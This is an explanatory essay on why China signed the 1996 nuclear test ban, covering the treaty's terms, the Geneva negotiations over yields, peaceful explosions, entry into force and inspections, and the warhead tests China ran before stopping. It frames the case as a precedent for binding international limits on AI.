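# Why China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and what it suggests about binding limits on AI

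## What did China agree to when it signed the test ban?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their size, place or purpose. Diplomats negotiated it from 1994 to 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature in New York. Eight weeks earlier, on 29 July, China had conducted its forty-fifth nuclear test and announced that it would stop testing.

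China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Diplomats call the group the P5. In 1996 China's arsenal was far smaller than the American or Russian one, and it had tested far less. The test ban is relevant to artificial intelligence because it is a rare case in which China accepted a binding limit on a technology in which it trailed its rivals. A binding limit on AI would be an international legal duty not to build, train or use certain systems, or to do so only under agreed conditions.

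### What a nuclear test is for

A modern warhead works in two stages. Chemical explosives crush a plutonium core until a fission chain reaction runs through it, and the energy from that explosion sets off a second, larger one, driven partly by fusion. Engineers can test the explosives, detonators and electronics separately, without any nuclear yield. They cannot reproduce the conditions inside the nuclear explosion, where a small error can leave the first stage too weak to ignite the second. A full test shows whether the design works and provides measurements that physicists use to correct their computer models before the next design.

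Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, says most tests were done to prove that a new weapon worked as designed, and some to look for defects in types already deployed. Once testing stops, computer models become the main tool for judging whether an ageing warhead still works, or whether a change to it is safe. The more real explosions physicists have compared these models with, the more they can trust them. A state that has conducted a thousand tests has far more data for this than one that has conducted a few dozen, and a ban makes that difference permanent.

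The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) describes the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains confidence in American warheads without testing them and had a budget of about $8.8 billion in 2016. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the United States had the technical means to keep its stockpile safe and reliable without periodic tests. China's weapon scientists knew about this American advantage and worried about it. According to Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, people close to the Chinese military and the weapons laboratories did not oppose a ban as such but argued that their country was not technically ready for one.

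The argument has its limits. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate needs fewer kinds of warhead than one that plans to destroy hardened missile silos, so it loses less when it can no longer prove new designs. A test ban also prevents a better-equipped rival from proving new designs.

### China's position in 1996

The table compares China with the other four nuclear powers. The test counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the warhead estimates for 1995 come from the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

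| State | Nuclear tests | First test | Last test | Warheads, 1995 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 | 10,904 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 | 18,179 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 | 500 |
| Britain | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 | 234 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 | 234 |

China had carried out 45 tests, about 2 percent of the P5's total, or one for every 23 American tests. Only 22 were underground, and the other 23 were in the atmosphere.

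The warhead figures are less exact than they look, at least for China. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that China refuses to publish even basic information about its arsenal. Even for Britain, one of the more open nuclear states, they had recently had to raise their estimate of the 1970s peak substantially, to about 500 warheads. The figure of 234 for China is best read as "somewhere in the low hundreds". Any plausible error would still leave China's stockpile far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which were more than forty and more than seventy times as large.

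Britain had also held 45 tests, but its physicists could draw on American experience as well, so its total doesn't show that 45 are enough for a modern arsenal. Britain held 24 of its tests jointly with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and since 1958 an agreement has allowed the two governments to exchange information on warhead design. China had no such partner in 1996, and of the five states it had the least testing experience.

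### The treaty's terms

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or location. Under Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a party may not test a nuclear weapon by exploding it, or set off "any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not cause or encourage them elsewhere. Earlier treaties restricted tests only by place or size. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited them in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

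The article does not set a minimum yield for an explosion to count. The accepted reading is zero yield, meaning that no test may release any energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This leaves room for subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives but use too little plutonium, or compress it too weakly, for a chain reaction to sustain itself. The United States carried out 28 of these experiments between 1997 and August 2014 and maintains that they are lawful. Russia has reportedly carried them out too.

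The words "any other nuclear explosion" also cover peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning blasts for civil purposes such as excavation. China had wanted the treaty to allow these, and it got a small concession. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a conference may review the treaty every ten years and must consider whether to permit peaceful explosions if any party asks.

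The treaty relies first on the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of 337 facilities, to detect violations. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, reports that more than 90 percent of the facilities are running and that they detected every test North Korea has declared. Its data centre sends all signatories the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspicious event within hours. States can add evidence from their own satellites, seismic stations and other monitoring equipment, known as national technical means.

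Seismic data can show that an explosion occurred without showing that it was nuclear. For doubtful cases, the treaty provides for consultation between the states concerned, then for an on-site inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve. These provisions will apply only once the treaty enters into force, which has not yet happened.

The treaty's penalties are weak. In the most serious cases, as the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) explains, the parties can bring the matter to the attention of the United Nations, which in practice means the Security Council, where China has a veto.

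The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave under Article IX. It must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", explain those events and give six months' notice. Each state judges for itself whether this condition is met, so a government that believed its deterrent was failing, or that saw a rival resume testing, could invoke the clause.

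The most consequential provision turned out to be Article XIV, under which the treaty becomes binding law 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states all have nuclear technology and include the P5, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Any one of them can prevent the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. By July 2026, according to the CTBTO, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but nine Annex 2 ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The 35 Annex 2 ratifications were one fewer than ten years earlier, because Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

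### What a signature binds a state to

Because the treaty is not in force, China's obligations depend on exactly what it has done. A state can limit its testing in several ways, some more binding than others.

The loosest commitment is a moratorium, a state's own declaration that it will stop testing. India and Pakistan have both declared one since their 1998 tests, and neither has signed the treaty. A state can end a moratorium without breaking a treaty, and it can attach conditions. The 1992 American law that halted testing, for instance, allowed tests to resume after September 1996 if another country tested. China also declared a moratorium in July 1996.

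The next step is signature. A government that signs endorses the text and signals that it means to join, but for a treaty like the CTBT, it does not consent to be bound until it ratifies. Ratification usually requires approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Britain and France ratified together in April 1998, but even they are not yet bound by Article I itself, because the last step, entry into force, depends on other states.

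Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. China joined the Convention only in 1997, after signing the test ban, and the United States has never ratified it. For both countries, the duty therefore rests on customary international law, which many lawyers think Article 18 reflects.

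Signing alone commits a country not to conduct nuclear tests, since a test would plainly defeat the purpose of a treaty that bans them. The country may still keep a test site ready and run subcritical experiments there, and it does not have to admit inspectors or ratify the treaty by any particular date.

A signatory can also leave more easily than a party to a treaty in force. It only has to make clear that it does not intend to become a party, without citing extraordinary events or waiting six months. Whether a statement is clear enough can be disputed. In 2007 the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that the Bush administration did not support the treaty, did not intend to seek the Senate's consent and could give no guarantees about the testing moratorium. On one reading, the United States was then no longer bound by its duty as a signatory. It did not test, so the question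 never had to be settled.

Article 18 binds states that have ratified a treaty before it enters into force only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and thirty years is a long delay. Oddly, Britain and France, which have ratified, may therefore have a better legal argument for release than China, whose duty as a signatory has no such time limit.

China had already publicly promised not to test, but it could withdraw that promise at will. Signing the treaty in 1996 added a legal duty not to test, with a fairly easy way out. Signing did not subject China to the treaty's inspections, and China has never ratified it.

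### Why the signature counts as a real limit

China had joined arms control treaties before, but they had not limited its nuclear arsenal. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, the Seabed Treaty bans them on the ocean floor, and the Antarctic Treaty bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. China's forces did not depend on any of these places. Gill and Medeiros conclude that none of the three treaties genuinely limited China's arsenal or how it deployed its weapons, and they say the same of the protocols to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones that China had signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, let it keep its weapons. China also stayed out of the talks in which Washington and Moscow cut their stockpiles.

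The test ban was different because China was still testing nuclear weapons and its weapon scientists wanted to continue. According to Gill and Medeiros, it was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities. Eric Arnett, writing in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy.

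The limit was still narrow. The treaty restricts what a state can learn about new warheads, but not how many warheads of a proven design it may build, how much plutonium it may produce for them or what missiles may carry them. It left China free to modernise its delivery systems, which Arnett observed had become more important than modernising warheads. The limit also depends on China's compliance. China has acknowledged no test since July 1996, though the United States accused it in 2026 of testing in secret.

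Explanations for why a state in this position would sign are disputed and fall into three groups. The first is that China had already finished the tests it needed, so it lost little by accepting the ban. The second is that signing brought security and financial benefits, because the ban would also hold back the American and Russian programmes, while further testing put foreign aid and good relations with neighbours at risk. The third is that China's leaders were concerned about their country's standing, because refusal would have left it alone among the P5 and at odds with most of the developing world.

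## How did China go from condemning test bans to signing one?

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had concluded that treaty a year earlier, and it left them free to test underground. China had an obvious reason to object because it was about to start testing. As Lewis explains in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2004), it also saw the test ban talks as a Soviet excuse for refusing to help with the Chinese bomb.

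China offered an alternative. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to every government on 2 August 1963 to propose a conference of all heads of government on the complete prohibition and total destruction of nuclear weapons. The proposal had little chance of success, but it set out a position that China kept for decades. China wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and would accept a test ban only as a step towards that goal.

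China's policy began to change in the 1980s. China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980. In 1985 it told the conference it would reconsider its position on a test ban if members set up a committee on the subject, and a year later it said it would take part in one. In March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would no longer test in the atmosphere. This brought Chinese practice close to the terms of the 1963 treaty, which China has never joined. That spring, senior weapon scientists who expected a full ban asked the leadership to speed up underground testing.

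### The promise of 1993

By 1993 Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing. In July of that year China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told the American secretary of state that China would give "positive consideration" to a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996. In August the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate one. On 5 October, just after conducting another nuclear test, the Chinese government publicly promised to take an active part in the talks and work to conclude a treaty "no later than 1996".

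Chinese diplomats treated 1996 as the earliest acceptable date as well as the deadline. Rebecca Johnson recalls in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that they often complained of being rushed and cited the date to make clear that they meant no earlier. Johnson had run Greenpeace's test ban campaign before reporting on the talks from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations, and she later interviewed several of the ambassadors. Her book reflects her support for the treaty.

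Johnson and Jeffrey Lewis disagree about how far China had committed itself when the talks began. Johnson believes that China, like India, entered the talks without a definite decision to join the treaty and could not put off the choice any longer in 1996. Lewis, who interviewed Chinese and American participants and used declassified American documents, cites a State Department memorandum of February 1994 that mentioned "evidence that China plans to suspend testing in 1996". It was written for a meeting between Under Secretary Lynn Davis and her Chinese counterpart. Press reports said that Chinese officials privately told Davis they would be ready to sign by 1996. The American delegation in Geneva apparently never saw this information.

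Lewis has the better evidence on when China meant to stop testing. But a government can plan to stop testing without deciding which treaty terms it will accept, and taking part in the talks did not commit any country to signing. India participated fully for two and a half years and then refused to sign.

### Playing for time in Geneva

The talks opened on 25 January 1994. Under the Conference's consensus rule, any of its 38 members could hold up an agreement. The P5 also met privately every week. Sha Zukang recalls in *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014) that President Jiang Zemin appointed him disarmament ambassador and chief negotiator in early 1995. Johnson writes that he had political authority at home and a stronger team of technical and legal advisers, and she thinks China engaged more directly in the bargaining after he arrived.

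France and Britain shared China's wish for delay. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, wanted to finish before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of April 1995, while the nuclear powers still needed other states' votes to extend that treaty. In the summer of 1994 he prepared a complete draft. France wanted no major decisions before its presidential election in May 1995, and its ambassador threatened to walk out. Britain objected nearly as strongly, and China more mildly. Marín Bosch gave up on the draft, and the delegations kept working from a 93-page compilation of rival proposals. After that, nobody expected a treaty before 1996.

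The P5 also disagreed about how small an explosion had to be to escape the ban. The United States wanted to permit experiments with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT, described as a "whisper" in ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Johnson puts Britain's preference at about 45 kilograms, Russia's at 10 tonnes and France's at 100 to 300 tonnes. China named no figure and proposed banning any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", because it feared that the more advanced states would exploit loose wording to keep improving their weapons. According to Johnson, though, delegates understood that China would want a limit of perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on one.

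France accepted zero yield on 10 August 1995, and the United States did so the next day. In March 1996 China withdrew its own wording and accepted an Australian text, which became the ban in Article I. All five nuclear-weapon states now took the text to mean zero yield, the strict rule China had publicly asked for, although Russia did not formally confirm that reading until May.

### Peaceful explosions, no first use and satellites

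China made three other demands that Lewis calls "treaty-killing proposals": an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, a no-first-use pledge in the treaty and an international satellite monitoring system. He thinks they served to prevent an early agreement. Chinese participants confirmed to him in interviews that they had instructions not to agree to a test ban before 1996. China dropped or weakened all three demands between March and June of that year, which is consistent with his view. But the instructions concerned the date, so they do not prove that China attached no value to the demands.

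China held out longest for the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions. Sha argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per head could not give up a promising technology forever. Other governments replied that a device for a civil explosion is essentially indistinguishable from a bomb, so inspectors could not rule out that a state had learned something militarily useful from the explosion. India had described its own explosion of 1974 as peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union had abandoned their civil programmes, which had raised environmental concerns and brought few economic benefits.

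China offered to restrict the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions to the five recognised nuclear powers, under close international supervision. India proposed an amendment extending the right to any state that had already conducted one, which would have included India. Johnson thinks the Indians did not expect to succeed and partly wanted to make trouble for a rival. Even Pakistan, which had close relations with China, opposed any exemption. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 1995, 41 states co-sponsored an Australian paper stating that nobody had demonstrated any benefit from peaceful nuclear explosions.

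In February 1996 Iran gave China an opening by proposing a draft treaty under which members could approve a peaceful explosion by a four-fifths vote. Several governments that had opposed China's demand liked this idea because they assumed no request would ever get enough votes. Disarmament groups pointed out that weapon laboratories could justify years of design work as preparation for a request, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico then turned against the proposal. China next offered the other P5 members a deal in which it would accept the Australian wording in return for a separate article allowing peaceful explosions if all parties agreed.

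Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, left peaceful explosions out of the full draft he presented on 28 May. On 6 June Sha said China could accept a "temporary ban" on them. Canada's ambassador, Mark Moher, told a meeting of the Conference on Disarmament that the idea had no support there, and suggested that China record its view in a formal statement instead. Canada nevertheless helped China write a compromise, which Ramaker included in his second draft on 28 June.

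The treaty lets any party ask a review conference to permit peaceful nuclear explosions. The review conference and then an amendment conference would each have to agree by consensus, so any party could block the change at either stage. China could tell its public that it had kept the option open, while everyone else could be confident that it would never be used.

Lewis thinks Beijing must have known from the start that the demand would get little support. Johnson says most delegations at first took it for a bargaining chip, then began to doubt this as China put more effort and prestige into it. Both could be right if China made the demand to gain time and later found it awkward to withdraw with nothing in return.

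China wanted the treaty to contain security assurances, including a pledge from the United States never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy had used them first. China has made this promise, known as a no-first-use pledge, since its first test. The Americans had long refused to adopt a no-first-use policy and made clear that they would not discuss one in talks about testing. Many non-aligned states supported assurances in principle but would not delay the test ban for them. In an outline of March 1996, Ramaker put the Chinese article on assurances in brackets at the end, with three other Chinese proposals, a hint that none of them was likely to survive. China dropped its demand for assurances in June.

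The satellite proposal would have added an international system of satellites to the seismic and other stations that the treaty now uses. Other states thought it unnecessary and far too expensive. The idea made some sense for China, since a shared system would have given every member the kind of information that the United States already collected for itself. In March 1996, Sha signalled that China was reviewing its position. China then largely accepted Ramaker's May draft, which contained no satellite system, as the basis for the final negotiations.

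### Which states had to ratify

Delegates paid little attention to the conditions for entry into force until 1996, because in earlier negotiations these had usually been easy to settle near the end. They agreed that the P5 would have to ratify, but disagreed about whether India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapon programmes and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to as well.

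Many delegations wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, with no state named. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required any 65, so no single government could keep it from taking effect. The United States wanted to require ratification by at least the P5, and suggested that if the treaty had not taken effect after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining conditions. China, Russia and Britain insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan must ratify too. China regarded India as a regional competitor and did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test.

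Naming the three states beside the P5 would have seemed to recognise them as nuclear powers, so the negotiators looked for a neutral criterion that would include them. China first proposed all members of the Conference plus every state known to have nuclear reactors. After September 1995 it supported a Russian proposal for a list of 68 states that had reactors or nuclear research programmes according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects civil nuclear plants. Ramaker's May draft instead listed the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring system.

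The formula in the 28 June draft covered states that belonged to the newly expanded, 61-member Conference and had reactors or research programmes on the agency's lists. This produced the 44 names in Annex 2, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Lewis thinks China accepted the formula mainly because it made India's ratification necessary.

India had by then said that it would not join. In January it had demanded that the treaty take effect only after all parties had committed to abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years, which the P5 were never going to accept. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused to give up their own weapons. In early June George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned governments that they would defeat their own purpose if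 they made the treaty's entry into force depend on India's ratification. Ghose said in July that any country insisting on this condition "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

China shares responsibility for the clause with Russia and Britain, and accounts differ on how much it mattered to China. Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, was a negotiator and expert on the Chinese delegation, according to the biographical note in her *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999). Her *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) names ratification by all states capable of testing as one of two issues on which China "adhered toughly to its positions" towards the end. Sha confirmed to Johnson that it was very important, but Johnson notes that he never called it a condition for Chinese agreement, as he did with inspections and peaceful explosions. Britain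 was the most vocal supporter of a strict rule, and Ramaker feared that both Russia and China would reject his draft without one.

### The inspection dispute

Zou says the other issue on which China held firm was on-site inspection. The United States and China disagreed about what evidence could justify an inspection and how the members would approve one.

The Americans wanted states to be able to base an inspection request on their own national technical means as well as on data from the International Monitoring System. No other country had monitoring equipment as good as America's. China wanted national information to play only a "supplementary" role, and India and Pakistan also opposed giving it official standing. They feared that the United States could use evidence that others couldn't check to get inspectors into sensitive places. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, later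 told the Senate that many states saw the American position as "a license to spy".

The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would decide whether an inspection took place. The United States proposed a "red light" procedure, under which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the Council voted to stop it. China proposed a "green light" procedure, under which an inspection would need the votes of two thirds of the Council. Abstentions would therefore help the state requesting the inspection under the American proposal, but the state under suspicion under the Chinese one. The difference matters a good deal because many governments on the Council would rather not take sides against a large power.

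China had some reason to fear espionage. Inspectors at a test site might pick up technical secrets or use the visit as cover for spying on nearby facilities. Nobody knew how frequent or intrusive inspections would be, because no such system had ever operated. The United States had similar worries about its own sites and wanted to limit inspectors' access to them.

Ramaker's June draft gave each side part of what it wanted. It allowed inspection requests based on national technical means, as the Americans wished. It also required a vote to approve each inspection, as China wished, but by a simple majority of 26 votes instead of two thirds. Washington said it could "live with" this. China said the draft still did not reflect its position on some important issues and proposed amendments. Sha told the Conference that the "success or failure" of the negotiations would depend on inspections.

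The dispute then went to the two presidents. Bill Clinton wrote to Jiang Zemin on 26 June and 8 July. Jiang replied on 12 July that he hoped the two sides could agree before the Conference resumed on 29 July, so that it would not have to reopen the whole text and the treaty could still be signed that year. Lewis quotes this reply from Zou's account. It is good evidence that China's leaders by then wanted to sign, but it does not show what they would have done without a concession.

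### The last test

The two governments had still not agreed by 29 July, when China held its last acknowledged test and declared its moratorium.

The announcement was expected. After a test on 8 June, a *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) had repeated the 1993 promise, and China had said that it would test once more before stopping. But the announcement went further than China's earlier policy required. Sha had said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force, and some negotiators had taken this to mean that it would keep testing until then. The treaty is still not in force, so under that policy China could still be testing today.

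Sha circulated the government's statement to the Conference, attached to his *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*, document CD/1410. The statement presents the moratorium as a response to appeals from the many states without nuclear weapons and as a contribution to disarmament. It says China has built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" and praises the scientists, workers and soldiers who did so under very hard conditions. It sets no end date for the moratorium and does not make it depend on what other countries do.

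China used the statement to appeal to other governments for several measures that it had failed to get into the treaty, or had not tried to include, but it no longer made its agreement to the test ban depend on any of them. It asked all nuclear powers to promise no first use and to give binding assurances to states without nuclear weapons. It called on the major nuclear powers to abandon nuclear deterrence, on those with the largest arsenals to keep making deep cuts, and on any state with nuclear weapons abroad to bring them home. It also opposed space weapons and missile defences that would upset strategic stability, and repeated the old call for a convention to abolish nuclear weapons.

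According to Zou, China began the moratorium to increase confidence that it would sign on schedule and to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation and nuclear reductions. China stopped testing a week before it had an agreement on inspections. It gave up little leverage, since it could still refuse to sign and could end the moratorium at any time.

### The August deal and the signature

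American officials believed that China would not sign without a further concession on inspections. The two delegations negotiated intensively in early August and announced a compromise on the 6th. China accepted that a state could base a request for an inspection on national technical means, and the United States accepted that an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes. The table shows how each voting rule would have worked.

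| Voting rule | Origin | Needed to stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless a majority objects | First American proposal | 26 votes against |
| Needs 26 votes in favour | Ramaker's draft, 28 June | 26 members against, abstaining or absent |
| Needs 30 votes in favour | Deal of 6 August | 22 members against, abstaining or absent |
| Needs two thirds (34 votes) in favour | First Chinese proposal | 18 members against, abstaining or absent |

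Thirty is halfway between the 26 votes in Ramaker's draft and the 34 that China had first wanted. Raising the threshold from 26 to 30 means that a suspected state needs four fewer members to side with it or abstain. In exchange, China gave up its objection to American evidence. Agence France-Presse reported at the time that China also promised to win Pakistan's support and to help get the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly.

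It is hard to say whether China would have signed on the June terms. One member of the delegation told Lewis that Sha had made clear China could not. Other Chinese participants gave him different answers, and the delegation had disagreed about inspections. Lewis thinks the top leadership would have made the decision. China's concern about inspections outlasted the deal, so it was more than a bargaining position. Chinese negotiators proposed a list of permitted activities to give states fewer reasons to accuse one another. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including espionage. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, appears to have written to Qian Qichen that the United States understood this concern.

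Once the inspection dispute was over, India was the main obstacle. It objected to the 44-state formula and withheld its consent, so the Conference could not adopt the treaty or send it to the General Assembly. The talks ended on 22 August. Australia then took the text to the Assembly, where India had no veto. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Pakistan voted in favour but said it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed, which other delegations understood to mean until India signed.

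Taking the treaty to the General Assembly bypassed India's veto over the text, but the treaty still could not enter into force until India ratified it. China therefore had the clause it wanted, in a treaty that was unlikely to take effect for years. It signed on 24 September, immediately after the United States. Zou writes that China was not entirely satisfied with the final draft but considered it the best result that two and a half years of negotiation could have produced.

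## Had China already finished the tests it needed?

China may have signed because its weapon scientists had finished their work. They had spent a decade developing smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles and held their last tests in the summer of 1996, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Kulacki (2025) gives a version of this explanation in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, writing that China stopped testing later than the United States and Russia because its designers needed more time to perfect a warhead for a road-mobile intercontinental missile.

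The older warheads were too large and heavy for such a missile. According to documents that Lewis cites, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, believed in 1984 that China's arsenal relied on a few designs with yields of 15 kilotons, 3 megatons and 4 to 5 megatons. The heaviest needed very large missiles, which an enemy can find and destroy more easily than missiles on trucks or in submarines. With a smaller warhead, China could improve its arsenal's chances of surviving an attack without making the arsenal much bigger.

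### The designers' advice of 1986

Chinese scientists began working on smaller warheads in the 1970s, and this work soon overlapped with the development of a neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015) reconstructs the neutron bomb's history. General Zhang Aiping promoted the weapon from 1977. Some of the scientists objected that it was unnecessary and would delay the smaller warheads, but they gave way and studied the physics common to both. Five tests between 1982 and 1984 served both projects, and the last, in December 1984, was a success.

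China then stopped testing for thirty months. Lewis notes that the pause coincided with a Soviet moratorium and with the completion of China's first generation of nuclear missiles. By then, Chinese scientists had shown that the principles of a small warhead worked, but they had not turned them into a weapon, partly because the technology was expensive.

Two senior designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, worried that a test ban would come before China had finished the tests it needed. Both had directed the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which does theoretical work for the weapons programme. They reasoned that the United States was learning less and less from each additional test, so it could accept a ban whenever one became politically attractive. Deng, who was seriously ill, called a colleague, Hu Side, to the hospital and asked him to write to the Communist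 Party's Central Committee. In his report, dated 2 April 1986, Hu requested support for faster testing so that China could complete a small warhead before a ban. The Central Committee approved it and made Hu one of the two people in charge of planning the tests.

Lewis takes this story from a Chinese collection of biographies of the programme's founders. Such books celebrate their subjects, so this one may exaggerate how much the two men foresaw. The report came just after China had renounced atmospheric testing and offered to join a committee on a test ban, so the designers were reacting to a change in policy that had already begun. Still, if the account is broadly right, China spent ten years planning its tests on the assumption that testing would have to end.

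### The tests from 1987 to 1996

China carried out 13 tests between June 1987 and July 1996. It has never published an official list of their purposes, so outsiders have had to infer them. Lewis compared seismic estimates of each explosion's size with the missiles China was developing at the time. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang 2025) draws on Chinese-language sources that earlier researchers had not analysed. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, summarises many of Zhang's technical findings in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026). He argues that China has kept testing in secret and that the United States should worry about the results, but he gives page references for the figures he takes from Zhang.

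The table mostly follows Lewis. The neutron bomb's yield is Zhang's figure, as Schneider reports it, and the estimate for June 1996 comes from Australian seismologists quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996). The DF-21 is a medium-range missile, and the JL-1 is its submarine version. The DF-31 is a road-mobile intercontinental missile, and the JL-2 is its submarine counterpart.

| Date | Estimated yield | Probable purpose |
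|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | 200–300 kilotons | Warhead for the DF-21 and JL-1 |
| September 1988 | 1–2 kilotons | Neutron bomb |
| May 1990 | 10–30 kilotons | First stage of the DF-21 warhead, or a battlefield weapon |
| August 1990 | 200–300 kilotons | Warhead for the DF-21 and JL-1 |
| May 1992 | High | Large warhead |
| September 1992 | Low | New first stage for a smaller warhead |
| October 1993 | Full scale | Smaller warhead for the DF-31 |
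| June 1994 to August 1995 (four tests) | About 50–150 kilotons | Further trials of the same warhead |
| June and July 1996 (two events) | 20–80 kilotons in June | Effects of explosions on warheads, and reliability |

Some of these assignments are uncertain. Ray thinks the June 1987 test may have been for the DF-5, China's largest missile. As far as anyone outside China knows, China never deployed the neutron bomb it tested in 1988. One of the scientists said the design went into a "technology reserve".

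The September 1992 test was small, but Lewis considers it a turning point. China reportedly used it to test a non-spherical first stage. An elongated first stage can fit into a narrower warhead but is harder to design because the explosives must compress the plutonium evenly from an uneven shape. Sun Cheng Wei, a Chinese weapon scientist, spoke about spherical designs at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1994 and added that in the last few years "we've just been working at these watermelons".

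In October 1993, China publicly promised a treaty by 1996. Lewis thinks it also tested the complete DF-31 warhead for the first time that month. He infers that the leadership had approved a limited series of tests to add one new warhead to the arsenal by 1996.

Unlike Lewis, who describes one new warhead, Zhang describes two. The first, which he calls the "535", weighed 210 kilograms and had a yield of 425 kilotons. China tested it in 1992 for the DF-31. The designers boosted its round first stage by injecting a mixture of hydrogen isotopes to increase the yield and save weight. Zhang named the second warhead the "5×5" because he does not know its real designation. It had an oval first stage, weighed 95 kilograms and had a yield of 95 kilotons. China developed it between 1992 and 1996 for the DF-41, a later and larger missile.

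A yield of 425 kilotons would fit the large test of May 1992 much better than the small one in September. If Zhang is right, China had a warhead for the DF-31 before it named a date for the treaty, and it used most of the remaining tests for an even smaller one. Xue Bencheng, the chief engineer of the miniaturisation programme from 1990 to 1996, called one of the 1996 tests "a great spanning leap". Zhang had better sources than Lewis, who was writing two decades earlier, though outsiders can't check the weights and yields against official records. The two accounts agree that China used its last tests to finish a specific piece of work.

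### How much did China speed up?

Gill and Medeiros offer a simple calculation. China carried out 45 tests in the 381 months from October 1964 to July 1996, so its average rate was

45 ÷ 381 ≈ 0.118 tests a month.

At that rate of 0.118 tests a month, China would have carried out about three tests in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996 (0.118 × 25 ≈ 2.95), but it carried out six. They also point out that China had never before tested twice a year for three years in a row.

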